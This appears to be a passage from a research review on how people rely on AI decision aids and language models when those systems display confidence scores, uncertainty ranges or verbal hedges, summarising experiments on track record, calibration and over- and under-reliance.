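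It can be reasonable to check a reliable system less often. Suppose one aid makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases and another makes 20. If a user checks 90% of the first aid's cases and 10% of the second's, and catches every error in the cases she checks, she misses 20 errors with the first aid and 18 with the second, while making 800 fewer checks. But she misses 90% of the second aid's errors, which is dangerous if even one of them could be disastrous.

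Complacency could also produce the behaviour that the conjecture describes. In the conjecture, a user sees that a prediction is uncertain and follows it anyway, whereas a complacent user may never look at the uncertainty. Both users follow a wide prediction as if it were narrow, so an experiment that measures only final decisions can't distinguish between them.

The online experiments probably understate complacency. Their participants had only one task to attend to and saw each prediction right after giving their own answer. A nurse who sees a risk score among dozens of other readings works in conditions more like those in the flight simulator.

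### Why people follow good models too little

In a pilot for He and colleagues' loan experiment, people working without advice were right 43% of the time, partly because the researchers had included difficult cases. In the main experiment, participants who had the system's advice were right 52% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own skill, but they did not ask participants how well they thought they had done.

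*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) measured how people's estimates of their own performance affected their reliance on an AI system, among 249 people solving logic problems. Participants who overestimated their performance relied on the system less than the others. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes helped them judge their performance more accurately. Afterwards, those who had overrated themselves relied on the system more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse. Underrating themselves had apparently led them to rely on the system sensibly before the tutorial.

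Seeing a model make a mistake can also make people rely on it less. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it had outperformed human forecasters. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes. Later work by the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

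This seems to conflict with the speed-dating experiment, in which people relied more on the model after learning that it had made four mistakes in 20. One difference is that those participants saw only a total, and never learned which predictions were wrong. An individual mistake is more vivid, particularly if the right answer looks obvious afterwards. Other experiments fit this explanation:

- Yu and colleagues, as Yin and colleagues report, had people use an automated system to find faulty products. Failures affected trust more than successes did.
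- In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected a system's image detections trusted it less than people who did not. Whether its accuracy changed during the task had no detectable effect on trust.
- You and colleagues, whom *Knowing About Knowing* cites, showed people a model's past performance as a series of numbers instead of an average, and people then made less use of its advice. They attribute this to the extra mental effort, but a series also makes individual failures easier to see.

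People may also avoid models in domains where nobody can predict well. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. People mind the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by $50 more than the difference between missing by $500 and by $550, so they favour methods that offer some chance of a nearly perfect answer, even if their average error is larger.

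Suppose a model's rent estimates are always off by $100, while a user's own guesses are off by $10 half the time and by $220 the other half. Her average error is $115, so the model is better. But if her displeasure equals the square root of the error, it averages 10 with the model and about 9 with her own guesses, so she will prefer her own. Her guesses would lose this advantage in a more predictable domain, where the model often came within a few dollars.

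If the same preference applies to single cases, people will probably abandon a good model's point prediction when its distribution is wide, contrary to the conjecture. If Alice cared mainly about near-perfect answers, she would pick one of the two peaks over the marked price, however good the model's record was. But Dietvorst and Bharti varied how predictable whole domains were, so their studies don't show whether people respond this way to one uncertain prediction from a usually precise model.

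## Experiments that vary accuracy and confidence together

To test whether a strong record weakens people's response to uncertainty, researchers have to vary a model's record and the uncertainty it shows in the same experiment. Rechkemmer and Yin did this with confidence scores, and their study comes closest to testing the conjecture. They found that reliance depended on the model's accuracy and hardly at all on its confidence. Because of the study's design, this result supports the conjecture much less strongly than it appears to.

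### Speed dating with a confidence score

The 1,224 participants, all American online workers, each judged 40 cases of the speed-dating task from Yin's earlier experiments. This time, a confidence score appeared next to each of the model's answers. After each final answer, participants estimated the chance that the model was right. Everyone earned $1.50, plus $1 if their final answer to one randomly chosen case was correct.

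Three features of the model differed between participants, which made eight groups:

- Its confidence scores were between 50% and 80% on all 40 cases, or between 80% and 100% on all 40.
- Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%.
- It was right on 11 of the first 20 cases (55%) or on 19 of them (95%). Participants learned this total, and their own, only after finishing those cases.

On the last 20 cases, the model gave everyone the same answers, and 16 of them were right.

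The table shows the effect, in *Cohen's d*, of raising each feature from its lower to its higher level. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for people whose model scored 11 and the second is for people whose model scored 19.

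| | Belief that the model is right | Agreement | Switching | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first 20 cases | 0.72, 0.47 | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Stated accuracy, first 20 cases | 0.26, 0.29 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.17, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.21 |
| Confidence, last 20 cases | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy, last 20 cases | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy, last 20 cases | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

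People noticed the confidence scores, because higher confidence made them think the model's answers were more likely to be right. But on the last 20 cases they followed a confident model about as often as an unconfident one. Seeing the model score 19 instead of 11 had a far larger effect on how often they followed it.

Before people saw the model's score, the contrast was much smaller. When the two figures in each cell are averaged, the effect on agreement was 0.14 for confidence and 0.16 for stated accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin call the evidence for an effect of confidence unreliable, since each half of the sample gives a margin of error of about 0.16. Combining the halves reduces the margin to about 0.11, so confidence probably did raise agreement slightly. The finding that accuracy matters more than confidence therefore comes mostly from observed accuracy. Even that comparison isn't quite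 fair, because observed accuracy differed by 40 percentage points between groups, while the midpoints of the two confidence ranges were only 25 points apart.

### Did the record weaken the effect of confidence?

If a strong record weakens people's response to uncertainty, confidence should have affected reliance less after a score of 19 than after a score of 11. Rechkemmer and Yin report in their supplement that the effect of confidence did not differ significantly between the two scores, either for agreement (p = 0.435) or for switching (p = 0.711). Stated accuracy also did not significantly change the effect of confidence on agreement (p = 0.999) or switching (p = 0.747).

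This is weak evidence against the conjecture. The margin of error on the effect of confidence is about 0.11 on the last 20 cases. The interaction compares two such effects, each estimated from half the participants, so its margin is twice as large, about 0.22. The estimated effect of confidence on switching was only 0.04, so an excellent record had little effect to weaken, and the experiment could not have detected such a small change.

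Confidence did affect people's beliefs, but the result goes against the conjecture. Higher confidence raised people's belief in the model's answers more when the stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60% (d = 0.23 on the last 20 cases, p = 0.029). Perhaps a good record makes the confidence scores more believable. If the same were true when uncertainty is shown as the width of a distribution, a strong record would make people more responsive to width.

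### Confidence as a second track record

As in the rent study, no participant saw a usually confident model become unsure about one case, because each participant saw scores from only one of the two ranges. Scores varied within each range, but Rechkemmer and Yin compared only group averages, so their results don't show whether anyone relied less on a 55% prediction than on a 75% one. Participants would have had little reason to rely less on lower scores from three of the four models behind the predictions. Across the 40 cases, the correlation between the score and being right was 0.64 for a neural network but only 0.18 to 0.28 for the other three models, too low to be statistically significant.

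Confidence scores that are always high or always low mainly describe the model's average accuracy. After 20 cases, participants had a better guide to that average, because they had seen how many the model got right. In half of the groups, the confidence scores conflicted with this record. A calibrated model that is always at least 80% confident will get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right at most 1% of the time, and one that is never more than 80% confident will get 19 or more right at most 7% of the time. A sensible participant in these groups would conclude that the confidence scores were too high or too low, and go by the results she had seen. Someone whose model got 19 right should have expected it to do well whether its confidence scores were high or low, so ignoring them was hardly a mistake.

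Rechkemmer and Yin offer a similar explanation, that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate, particularly after checking the accuracy for themselves. But Rechkemmer and Yin warn against reading too much into 20 cases. A score of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

A model with a stated accuracy of 90% and a score of 95% is excellent for this task by most standards. Participants' own first answers were right only 54% of the time on the first 20 cases and 63% on the last 20. As in Yin's earlier experiments, nearly everyone, even people who saw low confidence scores, would have done better on the last 20 cases by following the model every time, so the experiment provides no evidence of overreliance.

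Confidence changed what people believed but not what they did, which remains odd. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no answer changes only when a belief crosses a threshold. A participant who thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is right already has reason to follow it, so raising that to 67%, about the average effect of high confidence, doesn't change her answer. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest this explanation. They also suggest that participants may have used the confidence score as a starting point when asked for a number on the same scale, in which case the measured effect on belief overstates how much their beliefs changed.

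The model also answers only yes or no, so its confidence in one answer determines the entire predictive distribution. If it is 70% confident in "yes", it gives "no" a probability of 30%. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a distribution with two peaks or a long tail.

### When confidence varies from case to case

People do respond to a model's confidence when it differs between the predictions they see. Rechkemmer and Yin report that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people trusted a model more on the cases where its confidence was high. According to the summary of that study in *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), explanations of the predictions did not help people distinguish confident predictions from unconfident ones.

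Papantonis and Belle adapted the task for an experiment that bears more directly on the conjecture. They asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. After 12 practice cases with the true answers, each person judged 16 more. The model's confidence was at most 65% on half of these and at least 80% on the other half. The model was right on about three-quarters of the cases the researchers had chosen.

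One group saw only the model's answer. A second also saw its confidence score. A third saw the score and the model's accuracy for each kind of answer, which was 91% when it predicted a salary below $100,000 and 59% when it predicted one above. A fourth group saw all of this and explanations. After each case, participants rated how much they had relied on the model.

People who saw only the confidence score reported relying on the model 9.8% more when it was confident (p < 0.001). In the two groups that also saw the accuracy figures, reported reliance hardly differed between confident and unconfident predictions. Showing the accuracy figures seems to have removed the response to confidence, which is close to what the conjecture predicts.

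But the experiment compared people who saw accuracy figures with people who didn't, rather than an excellent record with an ordinary one, and an accuracy of 59% is far from excellent. The groups had only about 28 people each, and participants' ratings of their own reliance may not match how much they relied on the model. The accuracy figures also depended on the model's answer, which gave participants another way to choose which predictions to follow.

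Papantonis and Belle think the accuracy figures give a more refined picture, because an 80% score means less if the model is right only half the time when it predicts that class. That is true if the scores are miscalibrated, but the accuracy figure adds nothing to calibrated scores. For example, predictions of a high salary could be right 59% of the time overall because nine-tenths of them are right 56% of the time and the rest are right 86% of the time. Someone who sees a calibrated score of 86% should go by that score, because going by the 59% would make her rely on the model too little.

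### Showing or hiding the confidence of better and worse models

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested whether showing a model's confidence has a different effect when the model is better. In the experiment, 135 people sorted 192 blurred images into 16 categories, such as cats, boats and ovens. Each person worked with one of three classifiers: one clearly worse than people at the task, one about as good and one better. After giving a first answer, participants saw either the classifier's top choice or all 16 categories in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. They learned the right answer after every image.

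Showing the best classifier's confidence reduced by 30% the odds that people changed their answer. Showing confidence raised those odds by 41% with the middling classifier and by 56% with the worst. For example, if people changed 25% of their answers without seeing confidence, seeing it would lower that to about 19% with the best classifier and raise it to about 34% with the worst.

With the best classifier, showing its uncertainty made people change their answers less, and they were right slightly more often (the odds of a correct final answer rose by 14%). If people disregarded the uncertainty of a model they knew to be good, showing it should have made the least difference with this classifier. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who don't see confidence go by the classifier's overall accuracy and follow a good one too much, even when they are sure of their own answer. On this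 account, a strong record causes overreliance, but showing case-level uncertainty reduces it.

This result calls for caution, partly because the measure counts any change of answer, and people who saw the shades could also switch to the classifier's second or third choice. The analysis adjusts for how blurred the images were but apparently treats each decision as independent, although each group had only 20 to 24 people, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, as the researchers point out, so they can't tell whether accuracy or calibration made the difference. With that classifier, showing confidence lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%.

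The results also do not show how people treated confident and unconfident predictions from the same classifier. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues varied whether people saw the classifier's confidence, but the conjecture is about how people respond to different levels of it.

Specialists can also benefit from seeing an aid's confidence. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that advised them about icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw continual updates on its confidence. Their display showed the current level and its recent history, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association.

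Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. McGuirl and Sarter argue that an overall figure makes it hard to decide whether to follow the aid in a particular case. Their experiment shows that trained people can use case-level confidence in a demanding task, which makes it less likely that specialists generally ignore it. But it compared two kinds of information and didn't compare a strong record with a weak one, so it doesn't show whether trained people would use case-level confidence less if they thought the aid was excellent.

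### When confidence and accuracy disagree

A model's confidence may not match its accuracy. In *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), each participant did an online image-sorting task with models that differed in both. The effect of accuracy depended on confidence. In most comparisons, people trusted a model least, worked more slowly and performed worse when it was confident but inaccurate.

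The nature of the task may explain why. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, describe a version in which people had 18 seconds to correct a model's labels on 15 pictures of animals. A green border meant at least 80% confidence and a yellow border meant less. Five labels were wrong each time, and all five had yellow borders. Someone who checked only those five pictures could spend 3.6 seconds on each, but if every border were green, she would have 1.2 seconds for each of the 15. Low confidence is therefore more useful when a model makes many mistakes than when it makes few.

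Confidence may therefore matter less for accurate models, as the conjecture predicts, even if people don't neglect it. The result also differs from the conjecture in that high confidence made people trust an inaccurate model less, whereas the conjecture assumes that people normally rely more on more certain predictions. Capiola and colleagues tested how accuracy and confidence combine, but their reported trust and performance results don't show whether people followed a good model's uncertain predictions too readily.

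Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, kept accuracy fixed and varied whether the confidence scores matched it. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, with help from a system that was right 70% of the time. The system's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants received no feedback on its accuracy.

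| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated system recognized whether it was overconfident or underconfident. Most thought its confidence was appropriate, and those with the overconfident system made more mistakes by following it.

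The difference in adoption between the highest and lowest confidence is about 1.3 standard deviations, while the largest effect of confidence on reliance in the speed-dating experiment was 0.16. The tasks differ, so the exact ratio means little. But people in the photograph task had no other guide to the system's quality, whereas people in the speed-dating task had read an accuracy figure before the first case. Rechkemmer and Yin suspected that confidence matters more when it is the only indicator people have, and the salary experiment fits that explanation. If they are right, knowing any accuracy record, even a poor one, may weaken people's response to confidence.

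In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on each practice case and on overall performance. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated system now recognized the problem. Participants with the overconfident system followed less of its wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its good advice. On balance, their results did not improve. They had learned not to accept the scores as given but apparently could not correct for the error. Someone who knows that scores are 10 points too high can subtract 10 points, but this is easy only if the error is about the same everywhere.

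### Learning whether to believe the scores

People can also learn from experience whether a model's confidence is informative. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw a question, a simulated system's answer and the system's confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

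Normally the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence score was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A participant who accepted every answer scoring above 45% and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of all answers correctly, compared with 70% for someone who always accepted. People in the control group saw 60 such answers and judged 89% correctly, so they were using the scores almost as well as possible.

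The confidence scores were easier to use than most. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated, but an answer with a score of 60% was always right and one with a score of 40% was always wrong. Participants also had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the system's. They knew the system's record in detail, because they had seen every outcome, but they still used its confidence scores. So people who know a system's record don't always ignore information about the individual case. They may use it when they can see for themselves that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

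Another group saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, after ten normal ones. Over the rest of the game, they bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly. A third group saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. Their bets fell less, but they then earned an average of 4.2 cents a question, compared with 4.0 in the group that saw the confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

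The five confident errors also made the system less accurate. It was expected to get 7 of 15 questions right, compared with 10.5 in the control group, so people may have bet less because of the lower accuracy. But the low-confidence right answers raised the expected number to 12, and people still bet less than in the control group. They must have been tracking how well the confidence scores matched the outcomes, as well as how often the system was right.

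In a further experiment, people recovered slowly after seeing confident errors. Those who had seen nine judged only 72% of answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% after that, compared with 92% throughout for people who had seen none. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets (p = 0.24). The system was never excellent, though, so the game doesn't show whether a strong record would make people forgive misleading scores sooner or stop looking at them.

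### Gig drivers planning their week

Most of these experiments involved short online tasks in which mistakes cost a few cents. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 ride-hailing and delivery drivers whose own earnings were at stake. A tool used past data from their city to recommend when to work and estimate what they would earn. The drivers could choose whether to follow its recommendations, and reported on seven working days.

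A driver was about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool after days when she thought her earnings had at least matched its estimate (p = 0.003). This held even among drivers who trusted the tool equally. Chen and colleagues describe it as an effect of perceived accuracy, but they count a driver as having found the tool accurate even if she earned much more than the estimate, so some of the effect may reflect days of good earnings. The measure of reliance also includes whether a driver completed the next day's survey, so one who lost interest in the study could be counted as having lost faith in the tool.

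Some drivers saw average estimates for the week and for each hour. Others saw daily averages instead of the weekly one. The rest saw a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic figure, with or without more cautious wording. Reliance was 18 points higher with the plain range than with the weekly average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19). It was 27 points higher with the range and cautious wording (p = 0.041), but daily averages without a range had the same effect.

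Of the four drivers who saw ranges and gave interviews, three said they had looked at the optimistic figure more than at the average, at least some of the time. One lost trust in the tool partly because the pessimistic figures seemed too low to be believable. These interviews are the clearest descriptions in this group of studies of how people use a numerical range. They suggest that showing uncertainty can also fail to make people cautious because people may pick the number they like from the range.

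Chen and colleagues kept only the terms that improved their statistical model, and the resulting model has no term for whether the effect of perceived accuracy differed between displays. With about 13 drivers per display, they could have detected such a difference only if it was very large.

### Which studies tested the interaction

Of these researchers, only Rechkemmer and Yin tested whether a model's record changes how much its confidence affects people's willingness to follow it. They found no such change, but confidence had almost no effect on that willingness in their experiment. The salary experiment gives some support to the weaker idea that people pay less attention to confidence once they have any accuracy figures. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that showing confidence reduced switching with their best classifier, which suggests the opposite.

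None of the studies varied a model's track record together with the width or shape of its numerical predictions, so they don't test how the two interact in cases like Alice's two peaks or the rent curves that prompted McGrath and colleagues' remark.

| Study | What differed | Accuracy | Test of whether the record changes the response to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechkemmer and Yin | Stated accuracy, observed accuracy, confidence range | 60% or 90% stated, 55% or 95% observed | Yes, with no significant interaction for reliance |
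| Papantonis and Belle | Confidence by case, information shown | About 75% | Partial: accuracy figures present or absent |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | Classifier, confidence shown or hidden | Worse than, similar to or better than people | Partial: whether confidence appeared, not its level |
| McGuirl and Sarter | Overall reliability or updated confidence | One overall figure | No |
| Capiola and colleagues | Accuracy and confidence of the model | Low or high | Yes for trust and performance |
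| Li and colleagues | Average confidence, feedback | 70% | No |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Number and kind of misleading scores | 70% on normal questions | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Form of the earnings estimate | As each driver perceived it | No interaction term in the final model |

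## Language models that express doubt

Chatbots run on *large language models*, which generate text in reply to almost any question. Suppose Alice asks a chatbot what her car is worth, and it answers, "I'm not sure, but probably around $20,000." It doesn't show her a predictive distribution, so she can't tell whether the doubt is over a few hundred dollars or between two prices $6,000 apart. She probably hasn't seen test results for the chatbot on used cars either. She can judge the answer only by its *hedge*, a phrase that expresses doubt, and her general impression of how good chatbots are.

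The conjecture substitutes this impression for the track record and the hedge for the distribution's width. Both are vaguer than the information people had in the earlier experiments, so a sensible person should combine them differently.

### How a record changes the meaning of a hedge

When a calibrated model gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, the user can rely on that figure without knowing the model's overall accuracy. "I'm not sure" doesn't give a number, so the user needs to know the overall accuracy to interpret it. Suppose a model hedges on 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The table shows how hedging relates to the chance that an answer is right, at two levels of overall accuracy.

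| Overall accuracy | Hedged answers right | Unhedged answers right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 69% | 42 points |
| 95% | 83% | 97% | 14 points |

A sensible user responds less to an expression of doubt when it comes from the better model. A strong record can weaken her response without any mistake on her part, as it can when she has reason to doubt the widths of the uncertainty intervals a model displays.

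This reasoning fails if the model's record comes from a different kind of task. A user may have seen the model get 95% of programming questions right, but it gets only 60% of medical questions right. She will treat a hedged medical answer as 83% likely to be right, when the true figure is 27%. This is less of a risk with a pricing model, because its test cases are cars much like Alice's.

A model's accuracy can change a lot when the same questions are asked in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 the same multiple-choice exam questions in five languages. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, got 59% right in English and 23% in German, which is no better than guessing among four options.

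Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that a general-purpose model can seem competent at everything, which hides its weaknesses in particular fields. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers may have had good reason to think the model wrote well, but good writing was little evidence that its citations were real.

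People seem to expect too much of language models. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' confidence matched the accuracy of the answers much more closely than people's did. On multiple-choice questions, people mainly erred by overestimating how likely the answers were to be right.

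Mark Steyvers, the study's lead author, calls this the "calibration gap" (UC Irvine, 2025). He also describes a "discrimination gap" between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. These gaps don't show that people disregard doubt, because the ordinary explanations left out much of the information in the models' confidence. To test the conjecture, researchers need to show users the models' doubt.

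### Hedges in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 online workers each answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine, "AI system A". The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no access to the system.

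| Group | Agreed with the system | Confidence in its answers (out of 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 3.95 | 64% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 3.66 | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 3.80 | 68% |
| No system | 58% | | 74% |

All three differences between the first-person group and the group without hedges were statistically significant. The impersonal group's differences were in the same direction but smaller, and none was significant. People without the system did best, at least partly because its answers were wrong half the time. Of those people, 93% said they based their answers on their own internet searches, compared with 19% of people who saw unhedged answers.

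The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within the same group, using an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues reported how often people answered correctly. Because the questions were yes-or-no, this also gives the share who accepted the system's answer.

| Group | Accepted right answers: unhedged | Hedged | Accepted wrong answers: unhedged | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
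| First-person hedges | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal hedges | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

Impersonal hedges reduced agreement more than first-person hedges did. Across all eight questions, people agreed with 85% of the unhedged answers and 71% of the impersonally hedged ones, a significant difference. In the first-person group, people agreed with 80% of the unhedged answers and 73% of the hedged ones, which was not a significant difference.

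The first-person hedges may have worked partly by lowering people's opinion of the whole system. People who saw these hedges accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while people who never saw a hedge accepted 67% of the wrong answers. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future. When asked why the system had expressed doubt, 21% of this group pointed to the system's limits, compared with 7% of the group that saw impersonal hedges.

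Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. People accepted hedged answers less often, but this did not reduce their overall accuracy, because the system was wrong so often. If people responded the same way to a more accurate system, random first-person hedges would reduce their accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges would do so above about 57%. Both figures are rough, since they rest on small differences between uncertain estimates, but they suggest that badly placed hedges do the most harm when the model is excellent.

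### The same words in different languages

How much doubt a phrase conveys also depends on how common it is. Rathi and colleagues asked their three models to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty in every answer. Weak expressions, like "I think", made up 59% of those GPT-4o used in Japanese but only 4% of those it used in English.

They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, with only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. People relied on the agent more in Japanese than in English for all kinds of expression, including the weak ones. If Japanese speakers often say "I think" out of politeness, it makes sense to read less doubt into the phrase.

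The table shows how often people relied on strongly worded answers, such as those beginning "It's definitely", and how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to the exam questions were wrong. Rathi and colleagues call the product of the two rates the overreliance risk.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
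| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The product of the reliance figures and the error rates is hard to interpret. The reliance figures come from geography questions and the error rates from exams in many subjects, so multiplying them assumes that a model's accuracy carries over from one task to the other. It is also not clearly a mistake to rely on an answer that is right 89% of the time when looking it up takes effort.

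Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, was wrong 70% of the time when it used strong wording in Japanese. The participants didn't know which model had written an answer, so they couldn't have trusted the same words less when a worse model wrote them. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. The two Llama models were about equally accurate however certain they sounded, so someone who ignored all the models' hedges would have lost little.

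### Hedges on the right answers and the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested what happens when a language model expresses doubt where it is likely to be wrong. In the study's puzzle, a person describes a piece and the model must pick it out from 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 seldom expressed doubt about which piece the person meant, asking for clarification after 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

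For the main experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges in which GPT-4.1 had placed a piece. They said whether they would accept the move or do something else, such as undo it or ask the model to explain. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each person saw one of five versions:

- the model's original message, which often just repeated the instruction
- that message with a precise description of the chosen piece
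- the description, with hedges that the researchers had added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones
- the description, with hedges wherever the model's own reported uncertainty was high
- the original message and a view of the puzzle board

The last column combines the two acceptance rates into the share of all cases in which people accepted a right move or questioned a wrong one.

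| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| View of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. With the researchers' hedges, they did almost as well as people who could see the board. But no real system could place hedges this way, because that would require knowing which moves were wrong.

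The model's own uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong among these moves. It hedged on 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong. People still took the hedges seriously, accepting 49% of the right moves that carried one, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. None of the overall differences between these hedges and the plain description was statistically significant, so the hedges may have done no harm on balance, but there is no sign that they helped.

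This is some evidence against the idea that people who think well of a model disregard its doubts. People who saw the original message gave a move a 78% chance of being right on average, so they began with a high opinion of the model. Hedges still changed what others from the same pool did. But they had formed this opinion from a few polite messages, without any record of success, and their choices had no effect on the puzzle.

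Kim and colleagues report a significant gain of nine points in accuracy with first-person hedges in the medical experiment, but Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging in that experiment did not make people more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues may have meant the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers within each group, where accuracy hardly differed, as one would expect if hedges were placed at random.

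### Experts with several AI teammates

People can become quite good at judging language models when they know the subject and see the results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents built on language models. For each of 1,440 decisions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two agents with explanations and numerical confidence scores, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. An agent picked at random would have been right 59% of the time.

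Gor and colleagues count a team as over-relying when it gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one, and as under-relying when it was wrong and didn't adopt an agent's right answer. Over-reliance occurred in 1.7% of 666 cases and under-reliance in 3.9% of 998. These rates are only approximate, because the cases add up to 1,664, more than the number of decisions, even though a team's first answer can't be both right and wrong.

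The low rate of over-reliance is also less impressive than it looks, because in 604 of the 666 cases at least one agent agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to change it. In the other 62, teams gave up the right answer in eight (12.9%). About half of the right answers that teams missed came from cases where one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. There were 31 such cases, and teams missed the right answer in 20 of them. As in Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiments, agreement made people trust a model that shared their mistake.

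An agent's reputation seems to have mattered more in choosing teammates than in judging their answers. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and had no information about their past performance, but over the rounds they learned to pick agents roughly in order of quality. When one agent answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ with 90% confidence, its team immediately barred it from answering on its own. But when teams revised an answer, they cited an agent's reputation only about 2% of the time, and its confidence score about as rarely. They relied far more often on whether the two agents agreed or on their own knowledge.

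The teams were probably right to pay little attention to the confidence scores. When they relied on confidence, they chose the right answer only about half the time, partly because 80% from one agent didn't mean the same as 80% from another. When agents disagreed, the teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end. The team members were experts who could discuss each answer with teammates, which few people do when they ask a chatbot about a symptom.

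### Whether a famous name weakens a hedge

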